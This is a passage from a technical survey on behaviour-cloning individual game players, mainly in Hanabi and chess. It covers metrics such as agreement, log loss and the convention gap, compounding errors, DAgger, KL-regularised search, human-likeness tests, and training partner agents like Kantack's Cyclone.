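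The measure also loses the main strength of agreement, its link between each move and the position where the person made it. Suppose a player exchanges queens in one position and avoids it in another, while the clone does the reverse. If the corresponding moves fall in the same cells of the map, the divergence is zero, although the clone was wrong both times. This should happen less often because the description of each move includes the board before it, but 225 cells are very few for all the situations in a champion's career.

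A 19-point fall in agreement, to 26.3%, is therefore hard to dismiss as natural variation. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search ahead, its agreement fell by only 5 to 10 points. If the objection to agreement is that people are inconsistent, log loss already accounts for that and still scores each move in the position where it was played. But a search doesn't automatically produce comparable probabilities, so the builder would first have to convert its move counts into probabilities and calibrate them. Until someone does that, the divergence is useful as an extra check on whether a clone's play is too uniform, but the result with search is weak evidence of a better clone.

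### The convention gap

Some habits matter a great deal to a partner but come up too rarely to affect an average. Conventions in Hanabi are a good example because researchers can measure their effect without first listing them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, define the measure behind the 26-point difference between predicted and actual failures in human games:

G = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

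For each of N plays, p̂ᵢ is the literal probability of failure, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

In one of their examples, a player knows only that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card is playable if it is the red 2 or a blue 4. After subtracting the cards in view, eight cards are possible: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight are playable, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players failed only 20% of the time in such cases, the gap would be 42.5 percentage points.

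Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player acts only on what they have seen and heard, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. Then every deck that fits the record was equally likely to lead to the partner's choices, so those choices give the player no reason to favour one deck over another. The literal probabilities are therefore right on average.

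A gap therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but it doesn't measure how much. A player who only plays cards that are certain to fit has a gap of zero, whatever the partner is trying to convey.

### A clone that kept one convention and lost another

Fukushima and Puphal used the gap to see which conventions remain after cloning. They trained a network on 1,700 two-player games from an online community, and kept another 158 for testing. The network therefore imitates a community rather than one person. They compared it with people in 425 other games from the same website. The training and test games came from a collection that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*.

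The table also includes level 5, the strongest agent in their study. It comes from a series in which level 1 learns to interpret past actions only literally, and each later level learns to interpret them as if the level below had taken them.

| Situation in which a player plays a card | People | Clone of people | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, just after a colour hint about it | about +51 to +52 | +59.9 | +56.8 |
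| Any card, just after a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | −5.7 | +13.7 |
| Any card, just after a number hint about another card | +41.1 | −8.1 | +10.3 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | +48.8 | −32.0 | +23.5 |
| Older card, with no hint about it | +43.2 | −17.6 | +18.3 |

The clone kept the common habit of treating a colour hint as a signal to play the card, but lost what Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference, where a player hints at one card to get their partner to play a different one. For example, if every stack has reached 1 and Ana points out a 3, Ben might infer that the card in an agreed position is the 2 they need first.

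People are very good at this. In 193 cases they played a card they had received no hint about, just after a colour hint about another card. Going by the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The clone rarely played its newest card without a hint about it, and 95.5% of those plays failed. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that it had learned to make such plays but not when people make them.

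To check that their method could preserve conventions, they trained a control clone in the same way, on the same amount of play by level 5. Across situations, its gaps had a correlation of 0.929 with those of the original. With 20,000 games, the correlation rose to 0.967. They had registered their predictions in advance, including the loss of indirect reference. Their explanation is that a clone preserves what is frequent in its data. Each kind of play without a hint made up only about 1% of the plays in the training data.

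The 1,700 games, at about 23 plays each, still contained roughly 750 indirect plays, but these were not enough.

### Was it the clone or its partner?

The result is harder to interpret because the gap depends on both players. The clones of people and of level 5 nearly always scored zero when they played with copies of themselves, so Fukushima and Puphal paired each clone with level 5 and measured only the clone's plays. Level 5 seldom makes indirect plays, so its hints may not signal them. Even a perfect copy of a human player might then fail by responding to a signal that level 5 did not send.

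Fukushima and colleagues analysed earlier games between people and three rule-based agents, and found that people's failure rate depended on their partner. The cards that people played had similar literal risks with all three agents, between 38% and 41%. But people failed 14.4% of the time with one agent and 34.4% with another, so the gap between literal risk and failure rate was 24.1 points with the first and 6.2 with the second. Most of the difference in failure rates came from what the agents' hints conveyed, not from how risky the players' choices looked.

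The control clone doesn't settle the matter, because it played with the agent it had learned to copy and so had no conventions that its partner didn't share. Fukushima and Puphal argue that the partner can't fully explain the −32.0 points for the newest card, since the control clone got +2.6 with the same partner. But that clone had never learned from people who make such plays on purpose, so it had less reason to make the same mistake.

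Separating the two explanations would not require any new games. The 158 held-out games should contain around 70 indirect plays. If the clone gives the recorded card a high probability in those situations, it has kept the convention and was only paired with an unsuitable partner. If the probability is low, it has lost the convention. This test uses ordinary agreement or log loss, calculated only for those situations.

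Fukushima and Puphal limit their claim in other ways. They tested only plain behaviour cloning with one network design, on at most about 18,300 training games. They did not test the stronger human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues built for their benchmark with far more games and further training. Because clones of level 5 improved steadily with more data, Fukushima and Puphal don't rule out that indirect reference would survive at that scale. Players outside this community, which teaches indirect reference, may not use it at all.

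### How little a lost habit would cost

A rough calculation shows how easily such a loss could go unnoticed in a log like Kantack's. The 425 human games contain 9,017 plays, or about 21 per game. Dizdarević and colleagues report an average of 65.45 turns for their two-player games. If games in the two collections are similar in length, about 32% of turns are plays, and a log of 376 decisions contains about 122 plays.

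In the 425 games, 2.64% of plays came just after a colour hint about another card, and 1.33% just after a number hint about another card. At those rates, 122 plays would include about five of these plays. A clone that got all five wrong would lose at most 1.3 percentage points of agreement, about half the standard error of Kantack's score. At the rates in the collection by Dizdarević and colleagues, which leaves out low-scoring games, there would be only two or three such plays, and the loss would be at most 0.7 points.

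Both estimates assume that the player uses indirect reference as often as this community does. Kantack may not have used it at all, since the only convention among his twelve factors is singling out a card. If he did, Cyclone could not have learned to do the same, because it can learn only what its factors describe.

At a rate of five plays in 376 decisions, a pair of players would make such a play about 0.8 times per game. A partner who relies on the convention would wait for a play that the clone never makes.

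Log loss is more sensitive to the problem. If a clone gave each of the five plays a probability of only 1%, those plays would add 0.061 to its average loss, more than five times what Carlson's personal vectors gained from 500 decisions. But this figure wouldn't show which habit was missing, or whether a single habit was responsible.

Scoring each kind of situation separately would show whether the clone lacks the convention, but the rare kinds seldom come up in ordinary play. To measure agreement on indirect plays to within 10 percentage points either way, a builder would need about 96 of them. At this rate, that would take some 7,500 decisions, or 230 games. It would be quicker to construct 96 positions where the convention applies and ask both the player and the clone for a move in each. The player's answers might differ from their choices in a real game, but the builder would at least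 learn whether this player uses the convention before relying on a clone that may lack it.

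## Letting the clone play whole games

An agreement test gives the clone one recorded situation at a time, so a wrong action has no effect on the situations that follow. In a whole game, one unusual play can lead to a position the player never gets into, where the log contains little evidence of what the player would do. The clone is then more likely to make further mistakes, and each can take the game further from anything in the log.

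### How mistakes compound

Suppose a clone has a 5% chance on each move of leaving the kinds of situation its log covers. The chance that it stays within familiar situations for 30 moves is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. It would spend an average of 15 of those moves in unfamiliar situations if it never returned after leaving, compared with 1.5 if it always returned immediately.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a general result of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose each move receives a penalty between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the clone makes a mistake in a situation the player would reach. Over T moves, the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the player's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer game has more moves on which the clone can make its first mistake, and more moves that the mistake can affect. A first mistake on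 move t can add at most T − t + 1 to the total penalty, and summing ε(T − t + 1) over all T moves gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²ε.

This bound is a worst case, and with a 5% error rate it is too loose to be useful. For 30 moves it gives 45, although the total can't exceed 30. The quadratic growth is easier to see when mistakes are rare. With a 0.1% chance of leaving familiar positions on each move, doubling the game from 30 moves to 60 raises the expected number of unfamiliar moves from 0.46 to 1.79, almost four times as many.

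ε can't be calculated from an agreement score. Kantack's clone disagreed with him on about 36% of decisions, but he might have made many of its choices on another day. The clone runs into trouble when it reaches a kind of position the player avoids, not just a new position, since almost every chess position after the opening is new to everyone.

The suspicious weight in Kantack's table, which rewards failed plays at two strikes, shows how much damage an error in a rare situation can do. Other factors aside, it would make the clone pick the card most likely to end the game. If only 10 of the 376 recorded decisions came at two strikes, getting all ten wrong would lower agreement by at most 2.7 percentage points, but in whole games the same error could reduce many scores to zero. The weight is probably a misprint, though a fitted weight could be just as wrong wherever the log has few examples.

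In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) trained networks to clone human players in twelve video games. The networks' prediction error kept falling throughout training, but their game scores hardly improved after the first 10% to 50% of it. The error was measured on the training data, so some of the fall probably came from memorisation.

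Their clones of individual players scored very differently in one level of the shooting game Doom, where the player has to keep collecting medical kits to survive. Three people got the highest possible score in every recorded game, an average of 20.9. Agents cloned from them averaged between 4 and 11, depending on the person, while random play scored 3.1. Kanervisto and colleagues think the differences came from how the three people played. Excellent games can also be poor training data, because a player who rarely gets into trouble leaves few examples of how to get out of it.

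### Asking the player about the clone's games

The most direct repair is to find out what the player would do in the situations the clone gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a procedure for this, DAgger, which is short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a clone on the log.
2. Let the clone play, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the player what they would do in each of those situations.
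4. Add the answers to the log, train the clone again on everything, and return to step 2.

The log gradually fills with the clone's typical difficulties and how the player gets out of them. If the player can usually recover from a single mistake, the gap between the clone's performance and the player's now grows in proportion to the length of the game instead of its square.

DAgger takes up a lot of the player's time. A two-player Hanabi game lasts about 65 turns, so the clone makes about 33 decisions. Ten games produce about 330 situations, nearly as many as Kantack's whole log. At 15 seconds each, the player would need about 80 minutes to answer them. The builder could ask only about situations where the clone's probabilities are spread over several actions, but DAgger would still take several rounds.

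Some players, such as a tournament opponent or a dead champion, can't be asked what they would do. Even a willing player may give unreliable answers about a bad situation they would never have got into, because they have no habit to report.

### Search that stays close to the clone

Search can repair some bad moves without any more work from the player. An unrestricted search produces strong play that doesn't look human. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore penalised search for departing from a policy cloned from people. In each situation, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

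Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

Q(a) is the expected value of action a, and τ(a) is the probability the clone gives it. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the clone, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight λ sets the price of moving away. For fixed values of Q, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ).

Take again the Hanabi player who hints, discards and plays with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a search expects these actions to lead to final scores of 18, 18.5 and 16, the weight has the following effect:

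| λ, in points | Hint | Discard | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the clone alone) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used an ordinary tree search, which approximately solves a closely related problem with the two policies swapped in the divergence. A setting that controls how widely the search explores replaces λ. At the best settings they tried, search raised agreement from 51.1% to 51.3% for the Maia trained on players rated 1100, from 53.2% to 54.3% for the one trained on players rated 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for a model of Go professionals. Log loss also improved once they converted the search results into suitable probabilities. At some settings, the model with search won over 90% of games against the same model without search and still predicted people better.

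The weight on the human policy has to be large enough. When Jacob and colleagues let the search depart furthest from the clone, agreement for the 1100 Maia fell to 47.4%. Too little weight may also explain why Maia lost accuracy when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it search, and why search reduced agreement so much for the sixteen elite players.

Search can also correct a clone's strength. According to Jacob and colleagues, the 1900 Maia plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates, except in very fast games. The weakest Maias, by contrast, seem to outperform the people they learned from when they stick to their most likely moves, because pooling many players averages out their individual mistakes. Someone building a personal clone could adjust λ until the clone's results match the player's, then check that its log loss on held-out decisions hasn't risen.

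All the human policies in these experiments were population models, and search may help less with a clone of one person. In an unfamiliar position, search supplies a sensible move, but it may not be the one this player would make. Search also removes bad habits. In the table, the weakest action almost disappears at a λ of 0.5. If the player chooses that action one time in ten, search makes the clone play better but less like the player.

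Carlson's Matilda (2026) builds on this idea, but learns how far the engine's evaluations should change Maia-3's probabilities instead of using a fixed λ. On blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised agreement from 60.1% to 66.1%. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's most probable move was a tactical mistake that the player avoided, reducing log loss in those positions by 41%.

Matilda gained much less for players rated below 2800, but it had no engine evaluations for most of their games, so this is not evidence against search. In a controlled comparison, adding the evaluations reduced log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. In Go, search improved predictions of professionals by about 2% and of strong amateurs hardly at all. Search seems to help mainly with predicting people who calculate deeply themselves. It may make an ordinary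 player's clone stronger without making it any more like the player.

### Comparing the clone's games with the player's

Once a clone can finish a game, the builder can compare its whole games with the player's. In Hanabi, the comparison could include the final score, the number of turns and strikes, and the proportions of hints, discards and plays. The clone and the player need the same partner, because the partner affects all of these figures. A clone that always moves instantly is easy to spot, so some models, such as Allie, also predict how long a person would think before moving.

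Twelve games can reveal only large differences. If a player's scores average 18 with a standard deviation of 4, the margin of error on that average is more than 2 points either way. The builder should also compare how much the figures vary, since a clone that scores 18 every time is unlike a player who swings between 12 and 24.

*Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* made an early comparison of this kind in 2021. Its agent for the shooting game learned first from 95 hours of play by many people and then from about three hours by one strong player. The paper divided the map into a 60 × 60 grid, recorded how much time the agent spent in each square, and measured similarity with the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution of time into another. The agent's distance from the strong player was 0.349, compared with 0.643 for the game's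 built-in bot and 0.970 for the many players' data.

The agent had therefore learned where this person tended to go. It got only 3.7 kills a minute against medium-difficulty bots, while a player of the same rank got 7.8. The agent worked from a small image without sound, which partly explains the gap.

Watching the agent play revealed behaviour that neither figure measured. It paused partway through turning, as if its mouse had reached the edge of the mouse pad, and an earlier version sometimes shot at chickens. But it lost track of enemies as soon as they went behind cover. It moved badly in a corner of the map that people rarely visit, and about once every ten minutes it got stuck in a position it couldn't escape. The last two faults are what one would expect from compounding error.

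In *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025), Smid, van der Putten and Plaat came closer to copying individuals. They built a simplified version of a Nintendo strategy game, in which each side commands four units on a small grid. They then trained the enemy to imitate the person playing against it. According to the 2026 conference version, six experienced players each supplied five rounds of play against a rule-based enemy.

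Each player's agent started with behaviour cloning. Further training rewarded it for winning and for actions that a second network couldn't distinguish from the player's. The agent then played five rounds against the player it imitated and five against someone else. Three of the six agents moved about as often as their players, but the agents rarely attacked and made poor use of favourable match-ups.

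*Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* suggests several reasons, including that attacking takes more steps to learn than moving. The rule-based enemy was also so hard to beat that players often had to retreat, so the agents learned to retreat. Another weakness of the comparison is that the players' figures came from games against an enemy that attacked whenever it could reach someone, while the agents' came from games against people. Even a perfect copy might attack less often against a different opponent.

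### Training a program to tell them apart

A builder can train a classifier to distinguish human games from the agent's, rather than choosing statistics by hand. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, did this for a tactical war game. An earlier classifier, which used 20 summary figures for each match, reached an F1 score of 0.58. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. A neural network that used up to 250 successive game states reached 0.92.

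Most of that performance came from running totals, such as damage dealt and grenades used. A network given only these totals reached 0.88, while one given only maps of the game reached 0.59. How the totals develop during a game may therefore be more informative than their final values. The new network also had far more training data, about 93,000 game logs instead of 800, so the improvement can't all be due to following the game over time.

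The 0.92 also overstates how well humans were recognised, because it averages the scores for recognising humans and bots, and 96% of the matches involved only bots. The precision and recall that Świechowski and Ślęzak report for human players give an F1 score of about 0.84. The bots chose moves by search and hand-written rules, so they were probably easier to detect than a clone trained on human games.

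To test a personal clone, the builder would train the classifier on the player's games and the clone's, then test it on new games from both. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference between them, although a better classifier might. A dozen games are far too few for this. With a short log, it would be more practical to check whether a network already trained to recognise many players by their moves attributes the clone's games to the player it imitates.

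### What judges can recognise

The best recent tests with human judges come from robotics. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 19 people watched videos of a simulated hand opening a door, hammering a nail, twirling a pen or moving a ball. These tasks were not games, and the agents were not clones of one person.

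In a ranking test published in November 2025, judges watched two videos and chose the more human-like one. In a separate test, one video always showed a human, and judges had to say which. An agent that people can't distinguish from a human would fool them half the time. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, May 2026) repeated both tests with 22 judges and newer agents.

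| Who controlled the hand | Preferred in ranking, 2025 | Fooled judges, 2025 | Preferred in ranking, 2026 | Fooled judges, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 74% | – | 71% | – |
| Best agent of 2025 | 71% | 39% | 48% | 37% |
| Best agent of 2026 | – | – | 54% | 43% |
| Plain behaviour cloning | 43% | 24% | Not included | 24% |

The best agents assemble their movements from short pieces of human motion and learn by trial and error which piece to use next. In the 2025 ranking, the best of them came within three points of a person, but it fooled only 39% of judges when they compared it directly with a person. Its ranking figure was high partly because it was often compared with clumsier agents. Against stronger agents in 2026, its ranking figure fell to 48%, although it fooled judges about as often as before. A ranking percentage therefore means little unless we know which other agents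 were ranked.

Plain cloning may have done badly because it completed only 11% of its tasks, so judges could have been noticing failure rather than an unhuman style. But competence wasn't enough, because judges preferred one agent trained mainly for reward in only 38% of comparisons, even though it succeeded 68% of the time. One judge complained that its hand seemed to glitch through the door handle.

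The 2026 figures have wide margins of error. If the trials were spread evenly, each agent had about 50 direct comparisons with a person, so the gap between 43% and 37% could easily be due to chance. Luqman and colleagues also drew each agent's clips from its five best attempts out of 25, which hides its worst failures. The judges also made mistakes. One mistook a real person for a machine because the hand overshot its target twice, and the researchers blame the overshooting on the remote control used for the recording.

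Even a perfect result would show only that an agent could pass as some human, not that it could pass as a particular person, which is a stronger claim. A good population model might fool every stranger who watched it, while the player's regular partner would notice within a few turns that it was not the player.

Self-recognition isn't reliable evidence either. In the *Fire Emblem* study, one player facing an agent trained on their own play noticed that it left its magic unit exposed, "which is a habit I have", and another noticed that it kept back "as I did". But a player facing an agent trained on a stranger also reported that it used the strategy that player had used earlier, only less cleverly. Players were no more satisfied with their own agent than with a stranger's, although with six people in each group the study could have detected only a large difference.

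### A test by people who know the player

A better test would use judges who know the player's style and include other players for comparison. Suppose Ana has a Hanabi clone of herself. She plays 20 new games with a fixed partner, and the clone and a colleague of similar strength play the same 20 shuffled decks with that partner. Ben and Ana's other regular partners then watch the games in pairs, with names and thinking times hidden, and say which game in each pair is Ana's.

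| Games in the pair | What to expect if the clone is good |
|---|---|
| Ana's and the colleague's | Judges pick Ana's game well over half the time |
| The clone's and the colleague's | Judges pick the clone's game about as often as they picked Ana's |
| Ana's and the clone's | Judges pick each about half the time |

The test could mislead without the pairs in the top row, because if Ben can't tell Ana from a colleague, his failure to tell her from the clone doesn't show that the clone plays like her in particular. Replacing the colleague with a population model would show whether fitting the clone to Ana added anything her friends can see.

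With 100 pairs of each kind, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more if only a few judges supply all the answers. The judges should also play some games with the clone, because they will notice when it doesn't respond to their hints, which they might miss as spectators.

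## Training a partner for the clone

A clone that can play whole games can play far more of them than its player has time for. A builder can put Ana's clone in Ana's seat and train a second agent to score well alongside it. The clone is then only a tool for training this partner, which is the product and doesn't have to play like Ana.

### Learning with a partner that never changes

The builder freezes the clone, so that its policy stays the same throughout training. If J(π, c) is the average score when a policy π plays with the clone c, training searches for

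π* = argmax_π J(π, c).

Game theorists call π* the best response to c. Self-play instead searches for the policy with the highest J(π, π). The policy changes in both seats at once, so the two copies can develop conventions that other players don't share. A frozen clone can't learn new conventions, so the new agent has to fit the ones the clone learned from the log. A hint, for example, helps only if the clone already responds to it usefully.

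Freezing the clone also simplifies the problem, because its replies become part of the game, like the shuffle of the deck, and ordinary single-player reinforcement learning can deal with them.

The clone's own policy is one of those the search could choose, so

J(π*, c) ≥ J(c, c).

The best response to a clone scores at least as well with it as a second copy of the clone would. Training can miss the best response, but it's no surprise when it finds a better partner than the second copy. Experiments need to show how much better that partner is, and whether it is still better when the person replaces the clone.

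Training a best response to the clone can raise scores considerably in simulation. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, a clone trained on many Hanabi players averaged 19.7 points with a copy of itself and 23.2 with a best response. According to the paper, the higher score may be partly due to overfitting. If the clone were perfect, a best response to it would also be the ideal partner for the people it imitates, but training adapts the partner to any faults in the clone as well.

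One weight in Kantack's clone rewards failed plays at two strikes, which may be a misprint. If it isn't, a partner trained with the clone would learn to put avoiding a second strike ahead of almost everything else, although no real teammate needs that protection.

### The origin in Overcooked

The method became popular through a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, as often as they can before time runs out. They can get in each other's way, and in some kitchens neither can make a soup alone.

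For each of five kitchens, the team recorded roughly 16 games played by pairs of people and divided them into two groups. They trained one clone on the first group to serve as a training partner, and a separate clone, the human proxy, on the second group to be used only for testing. They then trained agents with the same learning algorithm but different partners: copies of themselves, a changing population of other agents, or the training clone. Agents trained with the clone did best when they began with self-play and moved gradually to the clone.

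In simulated games with the proxy as partner, the agent trained with the clone scored much better than agents trained without human data. The clone itself usually scored somewhere in between.

Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of the three trained agents. The clone-trained agent did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Over all five, its advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. They guess that people, unlike the proxy, work out an agent's habits and adjust to them, which mostly helps agents with odd habits. The two kitchens without a clear advantage were also the ones where the clone was a poor model of people.

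The agents' behaviour was consistent with their scores. In one kitchen, the clone-trained agent used both pots, while the self-play agent used only the upper pot and waited there for soup as the person filled the lower pot.

Another explanation is that the clone helped because its erratic play exposed the agent to more kinds of situation, not because it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, since training with a varied population didn't help much, but they don't rule it out. The method is still in use, and Dizdarević and colleagues included it among the baselines for their Hanabi benchmark in 2025.

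### Cyclone's second phase

Kantack applied the same idea to a clone of one person. He put the frozen human-like version of Cyclone in one seat and a version with adjustable weights in the other, and repeated his search over four weights at a time. This time he ranked the combinations by the pair's average score. According to Johns Hopkins APL, Cyclone played just over 500,000 games with copies of him. If each combination again got 200 games, the search ran for about 31 rounds.

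Kantack calls the result the human-complementary version. The table compares its weights with those of the two earlier versions. It leaves out two weights for failed plays, which have the same values in the human-like and complementary versions.

| Factor | Complementary | Human-like | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a playable card | ∞ | 1 | 11 |
| Playing an unplayable card, two strikes | ∞ | 3 | 3 |
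| Partner playing a playable card | 10 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Discarding a card that is not endangered | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Discarding an unneeded card | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Playing a singled-out card | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hint that singles out a playable card | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Hint that singles out an unplayable card | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| Discarding a singled-out card | −2 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Any hint, per information token held | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

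The two infinite weights can't be meant literally. Infinity times any nonzero chance of success is still infinity, so the agent would play any card with any chance of fitting. A search that moves each weight a little up or down also couldn't have reached infinity. Kantack may have meant that this version always plays a card that is certain to fit and never risks a third strike, in which case the second infinity should be negative. Anyone rebuilding the agent will have to choose finite numbers.

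### Why the weights changed

The complementary version values a safe discard at 0.55, compared with 0.1 for the clone. According to Kantack, it discards more so that its human teammate can discard less, probably because Cyclone is better at judging which cards to throw away.

The clone's weights show why it would need such a partner. With one token left, the clone scores any hint at 0.5 and its best discard at 0.35. Other factors aside, it therefore never discards while the team has a token left, so its partner has to recover the tokens. The complementary version scores a safe discard above a hint that achieves nothing once the team is down to five tokens, because the hint then scores 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and the discard 0.55.

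But the self-play version values safe discards even more, at 0.8, and it learned that by playing with a copy of itself. Much of the change may therefore be a general improvement at Hanabi, which would help with any partner. It's also unclear whether Kantack himself spends tokens as freely as his clone. Johns Hopkins APL reports that he prioritises gathering them, which mostly means discarding. If that's accurate, the new partner learned to make up for a fault in the clone that Kantack doesn't share.

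The weight for a successful play by the partner rises from 1.5 to 10. Kantack reads this as the agent taking much more care that its teammate knows which cards are safe to play. But multiplying all of a version's weights by the same number has no effect, so ratios are a better comparison. A successful play by the partner is worth 15 safe discards to the clone, 18 to the complementary version and only 2.5 to the self-play version. By this measure, the complementary version weights its partner's plays only slightly more heavily than the clone does. The value of hinting for its own sake changed far more. A partner's successful play is worth three times as much as one token's addition to the value of a hint for the clone, and 100 times as much for the complementary version.

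Both versions add 3 points for giving a hint that singles out a playable card. The complementary version also subtracts 5 for singling out an unplayable one, a penalty the clone doesn't have. The penalty makes sense because the clone trusts hints. If a singled-out card has a literal chance p of being playable, the clone scores playing it at p − (1 − p) + 3, which is never below 2. The clone will play that card rather than discard, so a careless hint is likely to cause a strike.

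The weight for playing a singled-out card falls from 3 to 1.5, compared with 5 in the self-play version. Kantack explains that people are more prone to single out unplayable cards, so being singled out is a less reliable sign that a card is playable. Suppose 30 out of 100 cards are playable, and a partner singles out 18 of them. If the partner also singles out 7 of the 70 unplayable cards, 18 of the 25 singled-out cards are playable, or 72%. If the partner instead singles out 28 of the unplayable cards, 18 of the 46 singled-out cards are playable, or 39%.

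The complementary version still gives a lot of weight to its partner's hints. In the earlier example, Ana's hint singled out a red card that had a 2/9 chance of being playable on a literal reading. Even if a successful play added nothing to the score, playing the card would score 1.5 − 7/9 = 0.72, more than an ordinary safe discard.

Like the clone, the complementary version treats a singled-out card as one to play. But it is stricter than the clone about sending that signal, more cautious when it receives it, and more willing to discard.

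### Scores with different partners

Kantack tested the versions of Cyclone with each other and with people. The text of the paper gives these averages:

| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two people | 17 |
| Two copies of the complementary version | 20.1 |
| Two copies of the self-play version | 20.6 |
| Complementary version and self-play version | 20.8 |

Among the agents, the complementary version was the clone's best partner, as expected, since it was trained for that role. A person and this agent together also scored more than two people or two copies of the agent, although the exact figure appears only in a chart.

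Kantack argues from results like these that pairs with complementary strategies can beat pairs of identical players, and that self-play might hinder teamwork. If this is right, a person's best partner doesn't have to resemble them.

The mixed pair's average of 20.8 is weak support for it. Kantack gives a 95% margin of 0.3 points for each average that doesn't involve people, so the margin on the difference between two such averages is about 0.4. The mixed pair's lead of 0.2 over two self-play agents is well within that margin. Its lead of 0.7 over two complementary agents exceeds the margin, but the complementary agent was never trained to play with itself, so the comparison isn't demanding.

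The comparison with two people has a different weakness. A person may score higher with Cyclone than with another person because Cyclone counts cards and tracks hints without error. Any competent program might raise the score this way, even if its strategy doesn't complement the person's.

### When a similar partner is better

A similar result in chess can't be explained by raw strength. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes three agents built to play on a team with the human-like model Maia, and compares them with the much stronger engine Leela in the same role. On one measure of how far an agent's moves help its partner, two of the three were clearly ahead of Leela (0.46 against 0.15 and 1.88 against 0.12), and the third was about level. On another measure, the third agent did worse than Leela. All three were also better than Leela at tricking the opposing team, a skill with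 no equivalent in Hanabi.

An engine that plays brilliantly can leave its partner in positions the partner doesn't understand. This is a reason for the engine to adapt to its partner, but it doesn't show that the two should play differently, because sometimes the best way to adapt is to play as the partner does.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* tested a Hanabi agent trained against the clone of Hanabi players in general. Its 56 testers, recruited from several online communities, played with the agent and with a human expert. The 17 beginners averaged 14.8 points with the agent and 9.1 with the expert, and the 23 intermediate players averaged 19.5 with the agent and 14.6 with the expert. The 14 expert testers did better with another expert, averaging 23.1 points compared with 16.9 with the agent.

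The paper attributes this to experts having settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which they can quickly recognise in each other. So where players rely on elaborate shared signals, a partner who resembles them has a big advantage. The agent had learned from a clone of a mixed population with few such experts, and might have done better with a clone of the experts.

The groups are small. If the games are treated as independent, the experts' gap of 6.2 points has a margin of error of about 4.9, so it is probably real. The gaps for beginners and intermediate players are within their margins of error, so there may be no difference in those groups.

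Together with Cyclone's weights, this suggests that a good partner needs to share a person's conventions but can differ in almost everything else. Two players can divide up discarding, taking risks and spending the tokens, but a hint works only if both give it the same meaning.

### The competition

In 2021, Cyclone played with people it had never trained with, in a competition the laboratory ran for its staff. Four of the seven agents came from within the laboratory. The other three were existing Hanabi programs: Rainbow, Fireflower, and a version of the Simplified Action Decoder trained by off-belief learning, a method meant to stop agents from inventing private codes. The plan was for 21 people to play two games with each agent. The agents had anonymous names and carried nothing over from one game to the next.

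The complementary version of Cyclone won with an average of 16.5 points, about four more than the off-belief agent. With 21 people each playing two games with each agent, there should be 42 games per agent, but Kantack's chart is based on at least 49, and Johns Hopkins APL reports 40. According to the news story, Cyclone also outscored human-only teams, which is hard to reconcile with Kantack's average of 17 for pairs of people, both in his own tests and on the website Hanab.live.

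Kantack describes 16.5 as a record for play with people. He cites a previous best of 15.8, from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Other-play is a form of self-play in which the two copies of the agent see the colours shuffled differently, so they can't develop a code that relies on particular colours. Twenty members of a board game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts, each played one game with the agent. The average score was 15.75, with a standard error of 1.23.

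That standard error implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 points between games. If Cyclone's scores varied as much over its 42 games, the margin of error on the difference between the two agents would be about 2.9 points. Cyclone leads by only 0.75 points, so these results don't show which agent is better with people, even if the two groups of players were equally good.

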